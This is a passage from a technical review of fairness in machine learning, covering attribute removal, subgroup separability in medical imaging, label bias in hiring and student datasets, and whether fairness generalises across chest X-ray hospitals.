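Among the people with a faint shadow, 75% of the women are ill but only 33% of the men. A model that cannot tell the patient's sex does best by treating every faint shadow as a sign of illness, and gets 850 of the 1,000 images right. A model that detects sex from the image can treat faint shadows in men as harmless, and gets 875 right. Sex alone does not predict illness in this test set, but it helps when combined with the shadow. The test set is uniform but not conditionally unbiased, and a model that uses sex scores higher on it.

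If the women's scans were early only because of one hospital's referral policy, this advantage would disappear in a hospital with a different policy, and the uniform test would not reveal that.

Annotation disparities can also remain in a balanced test set. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a test set with equal numbers of recorded diagnoses for women and men will still include some ill women labelled as healthy.

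*No Fair Lunch* applies the idea to CIFAR-10S, the benchmark of colour and greyscale photographs. Turning a photograph grey also changes how the object in it looks, which may be a presentation disparity. This could explain why adversarial training did worse than no correction on this benchmark, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

### Why removing the attribute is futile on a random split

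The theorem uses two requirements, both stated in terms of mutual information. R_std stands for the features a network learns through standard training, and R_fair for those it learns through fair representation learning.

- Removal is effective if standard training would have encoded the attribute and fair representation learning does not: I_train(A; R_std) > I_train(A; R_fair) = 0.
- Removal is harmless if the fair features contain as much information about the test labels as the whole image does: I_test(Y; R_fair) = I_test(Y; X_Z, X_A).

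The proof goes as follows.

1. Fair features can depend only on X_Z. The attribute causes X_A, so any feature that varied with X_A would reveal something about the attribute.
2. Effective removal requires biased training data. If the training data are conditionally unbiased, X_A does not help to predict the label, so an ideal network ignores it. Its features then contain no information about the attribute, and there is nothing to remove.
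3. Harmless removal requires unbiased test data. The information in the whole image is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). Fair features come from X_Z alone, so they can contain no more than the first term. They match the total only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are conditionally unbiased.
4. Under same-distribution testing, the data would therefore have to be both biased and unbiased, which is impossible.

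In the example from the first section, the attribute matches the label in 95% of the training data and the proper feature matches it in 85%. On a random split, the two together contain about 0.79 bits of information about the label, and the proper feature alone contains 0.39, so removing the attribute discards about half of the available information. On a uniform test set, the attribute adds no information, so the whole image also contains only 0.39 bits and a model that uses just the proper feature loses nothing.

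Step 2 has a gap. As the first section noted, data in which the lesion fully determines the diagnosis are conditionally unbiased even if base rates differ by race. But when base rates differ, an accurate diagnosis is correlated with race, so standard features would contain information about the attribute. The theorem's conclusion still holds, by a different argument. Suppose that fair features retain all the information about the label. An ideal standard network keeps only the information needed to predict the label, so its features could be computed from the fair ones. They would then contain no information about the attribute either, and trying to remove it would again have achieved nothing.

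### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is ideal training, which means that the standard network uses all the information in the image that helps to predict the training label, and nothing else. A real network trained on few images may by chance learn to use irrelevant signs of the attribute. Removing them could then improve its accuracy even on a random split, much as other restrictions can keep a network from memorising noise. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

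The evidence on this assumption is mixed. In an earlier study, Jones and two co-authors froze trained disease networks and fitted a new final layer to predict the attribute. Networks trained on deliberately biased labels encoded more information about the attribute when the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two, which supports the assumption. The CIFAR-10S result counts against it, because a network trained only on colour images had features that distinguished colour from grey.

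The theorem also gives no estimate of the loss, and it concerns information rather than accuracy. If removing the attribute lowers a patient's estimated risk from 90% to 80%, some information is lost but the diagnosis stays the same.

The theorem also does not show that fair representation learning works when the test distribution is different. Fair features must come from X_Z (Step 1), but they may leave out much of it. A strict penalty also suppresses ideal features if they are correlated with the attribute, as with the coloured digits. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method helps in practice.

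### How easily an image reveals the attribute

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well a network can identify a patient's demographic group from an image, which they call subgroup separability. They scored this by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random member of one demographic group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

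| Images | Dataset | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the eye | PAPILA | Sex | 0.642 |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Age | 0.803 |
| Back of the eye | PAPILA | Age | 0.812 |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type | 0.891 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Age | 0.920 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Age | 0.930 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Race | 0.936 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Race | 0.951 |
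| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Sex | 0.980 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Sex | 0.986 |

Each attribute has two values, for example under 60 and 60 or over.

Separability affects who suffers from biased training data. A network's estimate is a weighted average over the demographic groups that the patient might belong to:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) × P(a | x).

Suppose 60% of ill women are wrongly labelled healthy in the training data, while the labels for men are correct. If the image reveals the patient's sex, the network learns that a woman with signs of the disease has a 40% chance of a positive label, so it predicts "healthy". If the image does not reveal the sex and half of the ill patients are women, the men's correct labels raise that chance to 70% for any patient with these signs, so the network predicts "ill" for both women and men.

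The same mechanism can also make the network miss the disease in men and women alike. This happens when women make up 90% of the ill patients, and the single figure falls to 46%. The gap in equalised odds is then zero, so comparing demographic groups would not detect the problem.

To test this, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker changed the labels of a random 25% of the ill patients in one demographic group to "healthy". For each row of the table, they trained ten networks with these labels and ten with the original ones. Where the AUC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. At higher AUCs, the group with the wrong labels lost more accuracy and the other was mostly unaffected.

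*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, reports that the size of the affected group also matters. The researchers grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network can easily recognise, and mislabelled some images from the majority manufacturer. The true-positive rate for these images was 0.898 when the validation labels were clean but 0.518 when they had the same bias as the training labels, so the choice of validation data had a large effect, as it did with the coloured digits.

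### Three kinds of bias in five datasets

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used the same five datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They kept one version of each training set as it was and made three biased versions by altering half of the ill patients in one demographic group:

- For a presentation disparity, they made these patients' images less sharp.
- For a prevalence disparity, they deleted the patients from the data.
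- For an annotation disparity, they changed the label to "healthy".

Depending on the attribute, the group with altered images was women, non-white patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. The test images were always unaltered.

They compared standard training with the adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn* and with a variant that removes information about the attribute separately within each class. They ran each of the three methods with five random seeds on four versions of the data for each of the eleven combinations, for a total of 660 training runs.

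When the training data were unaltered, the test set came from an ordinary random split. The adversarial method did no better than standard training for either demographic group in any of the eleven combinations, as the theorem predicts, and often did worse. Its performance fell furthest below standard training where the images contained little information about the attribute. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint signs of the attribute may be more closely entangled with signs of the disease, so that removing signs of the attribute also damages signs of the disease.

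With biased training data, the adversarial method beat standard training only for presentation disparities, and only where the attribute was easy to read from the image. Even there, accuracy for the disadvantaged demographic group rose by less than five percentage points. With the other two kinds of bias, or where the attribute was hard to read from the image, the method generally reduced accuracy, in some cases by well over ten points.

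The way the researchers injected the bias may explain part of this pattern. Only ill patients in one demographic group had artificially blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the demographic group. A network that learned to rely on blur would fail on the test images, which had none added. The adversarial method discourages the network from using features that reveal the demographic group, including blur. Deleting patients or changing labels leaves no such mark on an image. A real presentation disparity, such as a disease at an earlier stage, may be much harder to remove than blur.

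### How strong the link with separability is

Jones and colleagues averaged the results over the three kinds of bias and compared them with separability using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The eleven combinations form 55 pairs. A pair agrees if the combination with higher separability also had the better result for the adversarial method, and disagrees if it had the worse result. τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by 55.

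τ was 0.600 (p = 0.0099) for the unaltered demographic group, with 44 agreements and 11 disagreements. It was 0.564 (p = 0.0165) for the altered group, with 43 agreements and 12 disagreements. The variant that works within each class gave 0.673 and 0.600, respectively.

These correlations are good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence that separability causes it. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 use photographs of skin or eyes. Of the 55 pairs of combinations, 30 compare a chest X-ray combination with one of the others. If the adversarial method worked better on chest X-rays for some reason other than separability, and the order were otherwise random, τ would still be about 30/55, or 0.55. Dataset size could be such a reason, as PAPILA is the smallest of the five datasets and also has the lowest separability. Varying how visible an attribute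 is within a single dataset would be a better test.

The researchers also used the same strength of adversarial training for all datasets, and chose it so that the attribute predictor did no better than always guessing the more common demographic group. Weaker adversarial training might have done less damage on datasets where there was little to remove.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for segmentation, in which a network outlines an object or organ instead of naming a disease. It finds that methods that suppress information about the attribute do not outperform standard training when the labels are biased, and can cause levelling down. Separability again determined whether biased labels led to a gap between demographic groups or to worse results overall.

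### Which kind of independence to enforce

Fair representation learning usually makes features independent of the attribute across the whole training set, which leads to demographic parity. It can instead make them independent of the attribute among people with the same label, which leads to equalised odds. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right choice depends on how the data arose.

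Veitch and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance: a prediction should stay the same if only the attribute were different. For an X-ray, checking this would mean comparing a patient's image with the one the same patient would have had if they were of the other sex. Such pairs don't exist, so they derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data.

- If the label causes the input, as a disease causes signs on an X-ray, an invariant model satisfies equalised odds.
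- If the input causes the label, as the text of a review causes readers to find it helpful, and a hidden common cause links label and attribute, an invariant model satisfies demographic parity.
- If the input causes the label but the link comes only from how people selected the examples, an invariant model satisfies equalised odds, provided that the link is purely spurious.

A model can meet these conditions without being invariant, so they are necessary but not sufficient.

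Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of independence on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to encode a random attribute and trained models to predict the review's score. The score influences what the reviewer writes, so equalised odds is the matching condition. When they switched the attribute in the test reviews, the model with the matching penalty changed 1.4% of its predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. In another experiment, they trained models to recognise whether a review was about clothing, and swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the models more sensitive to the swap than no penalty did.

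A disease causes the signs on an image, so under this theory, equalised odds suits the medical datasets better than demographic parity, which the main method in the 660 runs enforces. This mismatch cannot fully explain the poor results, because the variant that works within each class targets equalised odds and showed the same trends.

### Pneumonia and sex

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) reports a more encouraging result for equalised odds. It assumes that pneumonia and sex both affect a chest X-ray but that pneumonia looks much the same in men and women. In the terms used above, this allows a prevalence disparity but no presentation or annotation disparity.

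Let R_ay be a model's average error on patients with attribute a and label y. Its overall error is

Σ_y P(y) × [ P(A = 0 | y) × R_0y + P(A = 1 | y) × R_1y ].

If the model's scores have the same distribution for men and women with the same label, which is a strict form of equalised odds, then R_0y = R_1y. The proportions of men and women no longer affect the total error, so it stays the same however strongly sex and pneumonia are correlated in the test data, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia doesn't change.

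A model's error can be constant but large, so Makar and D'Amour also show that the best model with constant error uses only the disease features and satisfies equalised odds. Like any accurate model, it violates demographic parity when base rates differ.

The experiment used X-rays from CheXpert, with training data selected so that 30% of the patients had pneumonia. Women made up 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. Across the six test sets, women's share of the patients with pneumonia ranged from 10% to 95%, and their share of the healthy patients changed accordingly. Standard training did best on the training distribution, but its performance fell quickly as the correlation between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A penalty for violating demographic parity made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction.

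A direct penalty for violating equalised odds also left some reliance on sex. Each training batch of 64 images included about 19 with pneumonia, and only two of those came from men, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The most stable method combined the weights from joint balancing, described in the section on several biases, with a penalty on any remaining dependence of the features on sex. This combination avoids the problem that perfect disease features are correlated with sex, but it scored lower than standard training on the training distribution.

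Removing the attribute may have looked more useful here than in the prevalence experiment of Jones and colleagues partly because the bias was stronger. In Makar and D'Amour's training data, 79% of the women but fewer than 5% of the men had pneumonia. Jones and colleagues deleted half of the ill patients from one demographic group, a much milder bias that would reduce a prevalence of 30% to about 18%. The attribute is then less useful in standard training, so removing it brings less benefit to offset the damage.

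The assumption about presentation also limits the result. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. Equalised odds would not have the same justification for such conditions.

### Whether the original images were unbiased

Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased, which is unlikely to be true. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) describe problems that chest X-ray data may already have: most of the patients are white, demographic groups differ in age and in how often they have each disease, and doctors may have missed diseases more often in some groups than in others.

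The test images were unaltered, so they would contain the same problems. A network that reproduced an existing tendency to miss disease in women would be scored as correct when it did so. The losses on the random splits are ambiguous for the same reason. They came from imperfect training if the data were conditionally unbiased, but otherwise they may be partly unavoidable, as the theorem predicts.

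Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker expect the existing bias to be smaller than the bias they injected, and therefore unlikely to change their main results. This is reasonable for large effects, such as the loss of accuracy when a quarter of the ill patients have the wrong label. But a modest number of wrong test labels could distort a gain of two or three points from fair representation learning.

A truly unbiased test set would solve this, but anyone who had such data could train on them. This objection is strongest when unbiased data are plentiful. A hospital might pay specialists to re-examine 1,000 X-rays under a single policy. That would be enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about 1.3 points, but too few to train a large network from scratch. The hospital could still use some of them to refit a network's last layer, as deep feature reweighting does with bird photographs.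 It would then have to compare fair representation learning with this simpler use of the same images.

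## Biased labels and the choice of an unbiased world

Many labels about people record a decision, such as whether a manager hired an applicant or the police arrested a suspect. If those decisions were unfair, test labels based on them are unfair too, and balancing the groups does not correct them. With an X-ray, a specialist can at least re-examine the image for signs of the disease.

### How a perfect judge can score 80%

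Suppose an employer has records on 100 people from each of two demographic groups, A and B. In each group, 50 people are truly qualified for the job. The records for A are correct, but past managers marked 40% of the qualified people in B as unqualified.

| Group B | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 30 | 20 |
| Truly unqualified | 0 | 50 |

A judge who always recognises qualified people agrees with the records on 80 of the 100 people in B. Suppose the 20 wrongly marked people, and nobody else in B, have a career break on their CVs. A model that rejects people in B with career breaks and judges everyone else correctly reproduces the records exactly. It scores 100% on B, although it is right about only 80 people.

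A uniform test set doesn't change this ranking. It gives half of B's weight to the 30 people recorded as qualified and half to the other 70. The perfect judge matches the records for all of the 30 but only 50 of the 70, so it averages 86% on B and has a worst-group accuracy of 71%. The copying model still scores 100% on both measures. The balancing also overcorrects, since truly qualified people now carry 64% of the weight in B and 50% in A.

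If the managers' errors had followed no pattern, no model could have reproduced them. Each qualified person in B would have a 60% chance of a positive record, so a model trained in the standard way would still approve all of them. As with the mislabelled patients in the previous section, the model's predictions would change only if that chance fell below one half.

### When a fairness constraint finds the right classifier

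Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint during training could undo such damage. They model two kinds of bias against group B:

- **Under-representation bias.** Each positive example from B stays in the training data with probability β and otherwise disappears.
- **Labelling bias.** Each positive example from B becomes a negative one with probability ν. In the employer's records, ν is 0.4.

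The assumptions are strong. The data on A are accurate. Each group has a best possible classifier, and this pair, h*, selects the same share of each group. In both groups, the true label differs from the prediction of h* in a share η of cases, chosen at random, so the true base rates are equal. The bias affects all positive examples in B alike, the model can tell the groups apart, and the training data are unlimited.

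The constraint that works best is equal opportunity, which is half of equalised odds. It requires equal true-positive rates and ignores false-positive rates. Let r be the share of people who belong to B. With labelling bias alone, h* has the lowest error on the biased data among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity there, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

For example, suppose a quarter of the people belong to B, h* approves half of each group, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4. Of the people in B whom h* approves, 80% are truly qualified, but only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% have a positive record. A classifier trained in the standard way therefore rejects everyone in B.

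| Accuracy on group B | h* | Rejecting everyone in B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 68% | 70% |
| True labels | 80% | 50% |

Under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, where its accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%. This loss far outweighs the two-point gain on B, so training selects h*. The left side of the inequality is 0.44, well above zero.

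The constraint allows h* because the wrong labels fall on qualified people at random, which leaves its true-positive rate on the recorded labels at 80% in both groups. Equalised odds would rule it out. Some of the people h* correctly approves in B are recorded as negative, so they count as false positives and raise its apparent false-positive rate there to 37%, compared with 20% in A.

With under-representation bias, equalised odds works as well as equal opportunity, but demographic parity fails. If half of each group is qualified and half of the qualified members of B are missing from the data, a perfect classifier approves a third of the remaining members of B, compared with half of A. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations with labelling bias. This seems to be a mistake when labelling bias is the only problem, because everyone is still in the data, so h*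 approves half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. In their model, demographic parity then recovers h* under the same inequality as equal opportunity.

Another remedy is to give positive examples from B more weight until their share matches that in A. This works for each kind of bias alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose a quarter of B is qualified, two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, and half of the qualified people have the wrong label. The recorded share of qualified people is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. By contrast, equal opportunity leads to h* however strong the two biases are, if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

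*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, as long as the most accurate classifier in the family is fair and meets the paper's definition of robustness.

However, equal opportunity does not help with the career breaks, because the copying model already satisfies it, with a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups on the recorded labels. The theorem assumes that the errors are random among the qualified people in B, but prejudice often follows a pattern that a model can learn.

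### Fairness and accuracy on simulated labels

Many experiments have found that fairer models are less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that this is often because researchers measure accuracy against biased labels, even though they blame the same label bias for unfairness when they design fair models.

To avoid this, they simulated data in which every person has both an unbiased label and a biased one, and trained models on the biased labels. One simulation was based on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and its models differed in how strongly their training pushed them towards equal selection rates. The fairer models were less accurate when the researchers measured accuracy against the biased labels, but more accurate when they measured it against the unbiased labels.

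The result depends on how Wick and colleagues built the simulation. They made the unbiased labels independent of the protected attribute, so a perfect classifier would select people from each group at roughly equal rates. They admit that this may seem to assume the conclusion, but point out that a fair classifier need not be accurate, since random guessing is fair too. They also accept that enforcing equal rates can reduce accuracy if the groups really differ. The experiment is good evidence that biased test labels can create an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the trade-off in the real COMPAS data comes from biased labels.

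They also simulated selection bias, in which the choice of training examples creates a correlation between attribute and label. The fairness methods they compared all failed here, except their own. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(mean predicted probability in the protected group − mean in the other group)².

The method computes this penalty on people without labels, so it can draw on a larger sample than the skewed training set.

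*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found that reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl proved that reweighting can correct label bias, but only for random errors in their idealised model. In *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), Legast, Calders and Fouss added controlled bias to real datasets that originally showed little discrimination. They also found that which methods work depends on the type of bias and other characteristics of the dataset.

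Correction methods also have limited success with label bias injected into image data. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports results on face photographs at two levels of bias. At the higher level, standard training was less accurate (77.0%, compared with 84.8% at the lower level) and had a larger gap in demographic parity (25 points, compared with 6). Of four earlier correction methods (FairBatch, FERM, BLO and BADS), only FERM was more accurate than standard training at that level, by one point.

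### Students with two labels

Simulations of biased labels usually change labels at random within a demographic group, but real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, adds that developers may simulate the kind of bias that their own method assumes. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore collected biased labels from real people.

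The researchers started from public data on 856 high-school students, half of them girls, and used exam results as the fair labels. Every student had taken the exam, so the outcome was known for all of them, whereas a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Volunteers then read short profiles that gave each student's sex and facts such as study time and alcohol consumption. Each volunteer ranked eight students and guessed their grades. The researchers first showed some volunteers material that made boys look like weaker students, to strengthen that stereotype.

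The researchers made the biased label for their main tests by changing the result to "fail" for the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight and to "pass" for the two highest. The other four kept their real result.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Pass under the biased label | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed, but biased label is "fail" | 54 (15% of those who passed) | 105 (30%) |
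| Failed, but biased label is "pass" | 17 (25% of those who failed) | 7 (9%) |

Someone who predicted every exam result correctly would agree with the biased labels of 83% of the girls and 74% of the boys.

Of the 159 students who passed but had a biased label of "fail", 94 studied for less than two hours a week. Among the students who drank most, a slightly larger share of girls than boys were wrongly labelled "fail", but the group had far more boys than girls. Some of the bias against boys therefore came from stereotypes about drinking and studying, and a model could reproduce that part without knowing anyone's sex.

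In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on both those labels and the exam results. Of the four correction methods they compared, "massaging", which changes some of the training labels, and "reduction", which repeatedly reweights the training errors, brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together. Both seemed to work well when tested on the biased labels, but on the exam results they were less accurate than no correction. The same discussion also ranks the uncorrected models last for accuracy, so this loss probably did not occur with every type of classifier. Situation testing, which compares similar people from the two groups, gave good results when combined with logistic regression.

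Lenders calls the effect of the two weaker methods "window dressing", because equal numbers of positive predictions do not ensure that the right people receive them. In the employer's records, a model must approve 20 more people in B to equalise approvals at 50 in each group, but all 70 remaining candidates have the same negative label. If it picks 20 at random, only about six will be qualified. The gap disappears, but the model's real accuracy on B falls from 80% to 71%. A good method would have to recognise that the people with career breaks otherwise resemble the qualified ones.

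Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used the student data in a benchmark of ten methods. They also trained on the biased labels, but varied how strongly each method enforced fairness, and considered parents' education as well as sex. On the biased test labels, accuracy fell as fairness increased. On the exam results, accuracy rose with fairness, and the methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse. The paper presents these results in a graph and does not quantify any method's gain.

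This is more encouraging than the results for massaging and reduction, but both studies use the same students, of whom there are only 856. Even if all of them were in the test set, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and each actual test set was much smaller. The reversal in the ranking of methods is therefore a reason to collect more datasets with two labels, as Defrance and colleagues recommend, but it is not yet a reliable guide to which method to use.

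Five large tasks based on US census data had only one label per person. On these tasks, the researchers looked for the method that performed best within a fixed limit on unfairness. This is reasonable if the labels are accurate, and they argue that the census data contain no label bias. If the labels were biased, the student results suggest that such a comparison could favour the wrong methods.

The exam result is only a less biased label, because some students may have had private tutors or more support at home. Lenders warns against using the data to test whether a method compensates for such inequalities. A university that wanted to identify talent might consider the exam results biased too, but one that wanted to know who had mastered the material might not.

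### Two beliefs that fit the same records

In the employer's records, 50% of A and 30% of B count as qualified. The records would look the same if the managers had been perfectly fair and only 30% of B were qualified. In that case, the copying model is right about everyone, and the supposedly perfect judge approves 20 unqualified people. As with the medical images, we cannot tell from the data alone which account is true.

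Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian gave this problem a general form in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish a construct space, which contains the qualities a decision ought to depend on, such as ability, from an observed space, which contains measurements, such as exam grades. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim about fairness needs an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

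The "what you see is what you get" worldview assumes that the observed data reflect people's real qualities with little distortion. The "we're all equal" worldview assumes that demographic groups do not differ in those qualities, so any difference in the data comes from somewhere else. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies both to predictions of reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high. Longer sentences based on that rate would be hard to justify if the true rates were equal.

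Real cases may fall between the two worldviews. If 40% of B were truly qualified, the records would understate that share and equal approval rates would overstate it.

The choice of worldview also affects the choice of fairness criterion. In *Bias preservation in machine learning* (2020), a paper on European non-discrimination law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a criterion "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity are bias preserving, so the copying model satisfies all three. Such a model can fail "bias transforming" criteria, such as demographic parity. The copying model fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of A and 30% of B.

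Despite the name, a bias-transforming criterion is not always better when the labels are unfair. Equal opportunity, which preserves bias in this sense, recovers the best classifier in Blum and Stangl's model, while demographic parity led to "window dressing" in the student data. Whether a criterion helps depends on how the errors arose, and the classification is not based on that.

### Objections to an ideal world

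An unbiased test set represents an ideal world, and a model's score on it measures how well the model would do in that world. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton object to measuring fairness by the distance between the actual world and an ideal one. They draw on a debate in political philosophy about whether a picture of a perfectly just society helps people decide how to act in an unjust one.

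The distance alone doesn't show what caused a gap, who should repair it, or what a particular remedy would do. Suppose an ideal employer would hire equally from A and B. If the real gap arose because managers misjudged people with career breaks, the employer could retrain the managers or reassess the rejected applicants. If it arose because people in B had no access to training, neither remedy would help much. A model that just raises B's approval rate brings the employer equally close to the ideal in both cases, but in the second it may place people in jobs they cannot yet do.

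This is a strong objection to treating a test score as a sufficient reason to use a model. It is a weaker argument for going back to a random split, because using one also relies on assumptions, usually unstated, that the recorded labels are correct and the existing correlations are acceptable. Weerts (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, finds that normative assumptions often remain implicit in both computer science and legal reasoning.

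Readers can at least criticise an ideal that is stated. Wick and colleagues stated that they had made the true labels independent of the protected attribute, so a reader who thinks this is wrong for some application knows which results to reject. The employer could similarly score each model twice, once assuming that the records are correct and once assuming that 40% of the qualified people in B have the wrong label. If the same model scores better both times, the employer can choose it without deciding which assumption is right. In the example, the ranking reverses, so the choice depends on the assumption.

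Evidence from outside the records can narrow the disagreement. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that demographic groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Before collecting their main data, Lenders and Calders showed volunteers eight student profiles and swapped the sex on the profiles for some of the volunteers. For several students, volunteers predicted lower grades when the profile described a boy. Because the profiles were otherwise identical, this is direct evidence of bias in the predictions, and it does not depend on assuming that boys and girls do equally well at school.

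## Chest X-rays in real hospitals

In almost every experiment so far, researchers chose the test distribution and usually removed or reversed the correlation between attribute and label. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model can't control this correlation among its patients, and it may be the same as in the training data, weaker or different.

### Which correlations persist

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fairness carries over from one hospital to others. It uses six public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, two from Bethesda, Maryland, and one each from Spain and Vietnam. The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), lists how often each label occurs by age, sex and race in the two largest collections. The table gives the rates for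 the youngest and oldest adults.

| Label | Boston, 18–40 | Boston, 80–100 | Stanford, 18–40 | Stanford, 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 6.8% | 22.9% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 8.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 44.2% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 3.6% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| No Finding | 64.0% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 3.7% |

Enlarged hearts are more common among the oldest patients in both Boston and Stanford, so a model that learned this link in Boston would still have its direction right at Stanford. The odds of pneumothorax, however, are 2.7 times as high in the youngest patients as in the oldest at Stanford, but only 1.2 times as high in Boston. A model trained at Stanford could therefore learn a link with age that is much weaker in Boston.

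These correlations are also much weaker than the planted ones. Across the four age bands, age and "No Finding" share about 0.05 bits of mutual information in Boston and 0.02 bits at Stanford, so moving to another hospital doesn't remove the link. In CIFAR-10S, class and colour shared 0.71 bits in training and zero at test.

### Fairness gaps in the original hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, one for each combination of the four labels above, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods were standard training, resampling, group DRO, averaging the network's weights over the course of training, and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. DANN removes information about the attribute from the features, and CDANN does so within each class.

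The researchers measured fairness by underdiagnosis, which is how often a network misses disease in people who have it. This is the false-negative rate for the three diseases but the false-positive rate for "No Finding", where a false positive means the network calls an ill person healthy. The fairness gap is the difference in this rate between two demographic groups, such as the youngest and oldest patients.

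Networks with standard training had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age bands. Their features also contained a great deal of information about all four attributes, although nobody had trained the networks to predict any of them. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that, on the Stanford data, a simple classifier could recover a patient's sex from the features of such networks with an AUC of 0.98.

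In Boston, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. This suggests that the networks used the attribute as a shortcut but doesn't prove it, since a network can encode an attribute without using it in its predictions.

Several corrections worked well on new images from the same hospital. Models trained the standard way had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients for cardiomegaly. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar overall AUC, and resampling narrowed the gaps in some tasks. These results are consistent with Jones and colleagues' theorem about removing attributes when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The theorem concerns lost information about the diagnosis, and it allows error rates to become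 more equal.

For "No Finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between demographic groups. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk are ill. For age, the correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85. A doctor who relied on the predicted risk could therefore overtreat one age group and undertreat another.

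Yang and colleagues also built a test set in which disease was equally common in every combination of age and race, similar to the uniform test sets in earlier sections. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained, so unequal base rates were only part of the explanation.

### Fairness at other hospitals

The researchers then tested the Boston networks on the other five collections. The networks with the highest AUC in Boston also tended to have the highest AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. The researchers correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of label and attribute. The correlation was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in eight. For effusion and age it was 0.98, so a network that was fair in Boston was almost certain to be among the fairer ones elsewhere. For pneumothorax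 and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so the fairest network in Boston would tend to be one of the less fair ones elsewhere.

A gap can open even if the original model had none. The researchers split the new gap between women and men into three parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + increase in women's error rate − increase in men's error rate.

For example, a network trained at Stanford to predict "No Finding" wrongly labelled ill women and ill men there as healthy about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about three points. Equalising the error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because they were already about equal.

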